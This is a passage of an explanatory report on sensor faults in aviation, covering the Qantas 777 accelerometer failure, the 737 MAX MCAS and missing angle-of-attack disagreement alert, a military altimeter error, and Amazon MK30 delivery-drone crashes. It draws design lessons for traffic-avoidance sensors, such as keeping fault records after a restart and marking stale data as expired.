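| 13 June 2001 | Accelerometer 5, which could still send large false values | A maintenance code for an internal failure |
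| 16 November 2004 | A processor | None |
| 30 May 2005 | A gyroscope | None |
| 1 August 2005 | Accelerometer 6 | A second maintenance code, and the status message "ADIRU" for the crew |

The unit correctly excluded accelerometer 5 in 2001 and recorded the fault. But its software did not check that record at startup, so the exclusion ended when the unit next lost power. When accelerometer 6 failed, the software excluded it and began using accelerometer 5 again. The unit then sent false accelerations to the flight controls and autopilot, while its navigation outputs remained correct.

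The first three failures shared one maintenance code, so the second and third produced no new message. The airline had three days to replace the unit after a status message appeared in the cockpit. Boeing told the ATSB that operators who replaced it sooner did so "on an economic basis, not a safety basis". Allowing this delay depended on the software keeping failed parts out of use.

The message shown to the crew identified the faulty unit but did not describe the fault. The crew also had no checklist for unreliable airspeed, because Boeing had designed the 777 to switch automatically to a good source. The pilot pressed the autothrottle's disconnect switches but left it armed, so it increased thrust again when it received a false low speed.

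The flight control computer limited the damage by providing a second layer of protection. It compared the accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and used the middle value. Boeing had kept this function even though its early analysis indicated that such false outputs could not occur and that the function was unnecessary. The case is strong evidence for keeping a simple independent check even when analysis shows no need for it.

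The software error had been present since the original certification. Another function suppressed it in one version until a 1998 update removed that protection. No certification test had combined a large false output, a restart and a second failure. Four weeks after the flight, the FAA ordered all 777 operators to install the older version. The manufacturer later corrected the error and tested the new software by failing several parts and then turning the power off and on. In December 2006, Boeing added the airspeed checklist that had been missing.

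A traffic sensor's health report should therefore distinguish "working" from "working with no spare left", and its fault record should be kept after a restart. Restarting a unit sometimes restores normal operation, as it did with the Qantas unit, but a restarted sensor should return to use only after passing a test that would reveal the recorded fault.

### A disagreement that most crews could not see

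The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically lowered the nose when the angle of attack seemed too high, used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor had a calibration error of about 21 degrees. Its output carried no failure warning, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crash killed 189 people (Karmini and Mason, 2019, *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*). In March 2019, MCAS acted on false readings from one sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and another 157 people died.

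Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when its two angle-of-attack sensors differed, but the software showed this alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which most airlines had not bought. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the contributing factors, along with reliance on one sensor and the lack of guidance on MCAS in crew manuals and training. According to the list published by World of Aviation, they also found that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond had followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

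The missing alert might have helped maintenance staff more than the pilots. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and investigators found that the missing alert contributed to an engineer's failure to correct it. During the accident flight, the crew already had a stall warning and messages about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. Another message could have taken up time and would not have shown them that MCAS was moving the nose. A disagreement between traffic sensors should likewise go into the maintenance record, even if the crew can do little about it in flight.

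According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the investigators recommended activating the alert. Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never commands more than the pilot can override.

With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is wrong. Switching MCAS off is a good response to a disagreement because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A traffic system has no equally safe default. If a camera reports a glider and a radar does not, ignoring both leaves the aircraft unprotected. The avoidance logic should instead keep the glider as a possibility, but give it less weight, until another measurement arrives.

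### An altimeter error that pilots did not know about

An altimeter can also mislead its users when it is working as designed. On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter's route had a ceiling of 200 feet, but its radio altimeter was correctly reading 278 feet, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave several probable causes, including the Army's failure to make pilots aware of the errors that its barometric altimeters could have while still within tolerance. As a result, the crew flew above the ceiling. The Army knew about these errors, but its pilot manuals never mentioned them. Newer helicopters use computers to correct for them.

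A health status of "working" would have been accurate here but would not have helped the pilots, who needed an error limit. Suppose an altimeter can read up to 100 feet low. A pilot who knows this can stay under a 200-foot ceiling by keeping the reading at or below 100 feet, or can ask for a route with more vertical separation. Without that figure, the pilot would consider a reading of 200 feet safe, even though the aircraft could be at 300 feet.

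### Delivery drones

A delivery drone has no pilot on board to notice an absurd height reading. On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones crashed four minutes apart at a test range in Oregon. The drones measured their altitude with lidar, which uses laser pulses to measure distance. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that the software registered a landing and stopped the propellers when one drone was 217 feet up and the other 183.

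Bloomberg reported, citing NTSB documents, that a software update had made the lidar more prone to errors caused by rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the official probable cause, "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which does not mention rain. The software update is therefore the only one of the two that is well established as a cause. The finding also does not establish whether the lidar marked its readings as valid.

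Amazon's previous drone also had two switches underneath that closed on contact with the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. By that account, both switches would have been open at 217 feet, and the software would not have accepted a landing from the lidar reading alone. Amazon called the reporting misleading and rejected the claim that the old switches would have prevented the crashes. It said that it had found other ways to replicate the switches. It later combined several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident, and the FAA approved the changes in March 2025.

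The argument for using different kinds of sensor is strong even if the switches were not essential. Both drones failed within minutes, so a second lidar running the same software might have made the same error. The software should also require more evidence before taking an action it cannot undo, such as stopping the propellers. A drone that wrongly stops them in the air will fall, while one that wrongly keeps them running on the ground wastes power and may injure someone nearby.

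Amazon also found that dust could sometimes corrupt an altitude sensor's readings. It paused the whole fleet to make changes, although it reported no safety event in service from the problem. Few public accounts describe an operator acting on a sensor weakness before it causes an accident in service.

NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025) describes a later test of traffic detection in which an employee deliberately flew another drone above an MK30 hovering over a delivery area. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but struck a cart the team had placed below. After landing, it made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The traffic report was correct, but the response required clear space below. Avoidance logic therefore needs to check the status of its obstacle data as well as its traffic data before choosing to descend.

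Old obstacle data contributed to the risk in October 2025, when two MK30 drones hit the same crane in Arizona. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) reproduces the board's factual account. Ground staff scanned the area at 6:58 a.m. and found no obstruction. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone struck it at 9:49, when the scan was almost three hours old. A time stamp with an expiry limit could have marked the scan result as out of date.

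The second drone left its base about seven minutes after the first collision and hit the crane at 9:58. The loss of the first drone was evidence of a hazard on the route or a fault that both aircraft might share. A fleet control system could have held later departures until someone had investigated. The factual account does not establish whether either drone's sensors detected the crane.

An Amazon drone clipped an internet cable in Texas in November 2025 and landed safely. On 20 November 2026, another hit a fibre-optic cable and a garage in Michigan and became tangled in power lines, according to Gil (2026), in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*. The FAA is investigating. Gil reported that the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) says both agencies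 are investigating. No published finding yet shows whether the drone's sensors failed, missed the cable while working normally, or detected it too late.
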